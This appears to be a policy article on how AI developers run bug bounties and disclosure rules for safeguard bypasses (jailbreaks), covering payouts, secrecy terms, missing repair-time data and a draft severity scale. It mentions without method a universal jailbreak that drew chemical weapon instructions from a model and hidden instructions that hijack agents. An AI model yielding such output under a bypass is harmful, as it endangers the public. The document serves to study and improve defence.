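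In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its biology reward from $25,000 to $50,000, but it offers more for the worst flaws in its ordinary software. An exceptional report can earn up to $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Low rewards could matter if someone else will pay for a bypass. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a bypass on the black market if developers offer no well-paid way to report it.

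OpenAI also has a public safety bounty, which covers problems such as hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent. When it opened in March, OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks and referred people who find them to its private campaigns. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted only six rewarded reports in the public programme, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may simply be robust. But because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why, outsiders can't tell whether the low count reflects robust systems, low publicity or strict grading.

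Some people who find a bypass have no suitable programme to report it to. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in more outside testing. But the secrecy terms he and Barton-Cooper criticise are in the developers' own rules.

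The same terms can keep other developers from repairing a weakness that their models share. Under the biology programmes, it isn't clear whether a tester who has reported a bypass to one developer is allowed to warn another. A tester who wants to avoid legal trouble may therefore tell only the company that paid.

### Why nobody knows how fast developers repair bypasses

Software vendors' repair times are much easier to measure. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in vulnerability research, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which publishes the dates of its reports and of the fixes. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For outside reports to Chrome in 2026, the median was between 36 and 45 days.

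No one appears to have published a similar measurement of repairs to AI safeguards in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for statistics on how long developers take to repair each model.

The secrecy terms help explain the gap. To calculate a repair time, a researcher needs the date of the report and the date of the fix. A tester knows when they reported a bypass but may not be allowed to disclose the date, even after the fix, and may never learn when the fix was made. The developer has both dates, but if it publishes only the repairs that went well, the average repair time will be too low.

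Most of what developers publish is about the tests. Anthropic reported that in one early bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat a prototype of its classifiers. HackerOne reported the number of testers and the prize money for the later public challenge. These figures show how much effort went into finding bypasses, but not how long a bypass stayed open after someone reported it.

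The timeline of the Fable 5 case is known because the government's order and the model's return were both public. But its nineteen days are a poor guide to how long ordinary repairs take. Anthropic does not say when Amazon's researchers made their report. It was also losing sales while the model was unavailable, which gave it more reason to hurry than a developer that can keep selling a model with an unrepaired bypass.

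Even with all the dates, researchers would have to decide when a partial repair counts. Suppose a developer blocks the reported prompts on day 10, but small variations still work until day 60. The repair took either 10 or 60 days, depending on the definition. For a useful statistic, researchers would count a bypass as repaired only after an independent tester had tried variations on it. They would also record how many harmless requests the new filter blocked, because a developer can repair almost any bypass quickly by making the model refuse far too many requests.

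### Pressure without publishing the method

Keeping a bypass secret can weaken the pressure to repair it, as it does with software flaws, but a publication deadline is harder to use with AI models. Someone who finds a way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon can't responsibly publish the method, so the developer has little reason to fear the deadline. Outsiders who never hear of the bypass can't press for a repair either.

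Developers also judge for themselves how serious a reported bypass is, often by rules they keep private. They have a reason to understate its severity, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a company may avoid acknowledging a report because a written record could help someone sue it for negligence.

They think outside pressure explains why Anthropic's cyberattack programme is more open than its biology programme. The company opened the cyberattack programme after the government order, when it badly needed to show that it could handle reports well. But the risks also differ. A vendor can fix a software flaw found by a model once someone publishes it, whereas publishing how to make a virus may help attackers even if nobody can develop a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give this as a reason for greater secrecy in biology.

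Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful bypass is unsafe while it still works, because others could use it to collect dangerous information. Publication may remain unsafe after the first developer repairs its model, if the bypass still works on other companies' models or on downloaded copies. A 90-day deadline that ends in full publication would therefore be a bad rule for biological and chemical risks.

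This does not justify keeping everything about a bypass secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but allow testers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a reasonable period has passed. Testers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Eventually, an independent organisation would receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company, and publish how often bypasses occur and how long repairs take.

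If attackers learn that a particular model has an unrepaired universal bypass, they know that a search is likely to succeed, much as they can learn where to look from Project Zero's early notices. Publishing repair times only after the flaws are fixed would help them much less, and customers and governments could still use the figures to see which developers were slow.

A common severity scale would make such figures easier to compare. Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing have drafted one for bypasses that help with cyberattacks. It rates how much a bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A bypass that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero on the last criterion. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it can make a secret bypass seem less urgent to repair.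 Under the draft, a developer can raise the final rating, for example when no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

Governments can also press developers for repairs without making a bypass public. Anthropic has promised to tell American officials about significant bypasses and to let them test its repairs independently, so they can object if a repair doesn't work. But officials may also overreact. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 order took a model away from all its users over a technique that exposed only routine defensive work, which several less capable models could already do.
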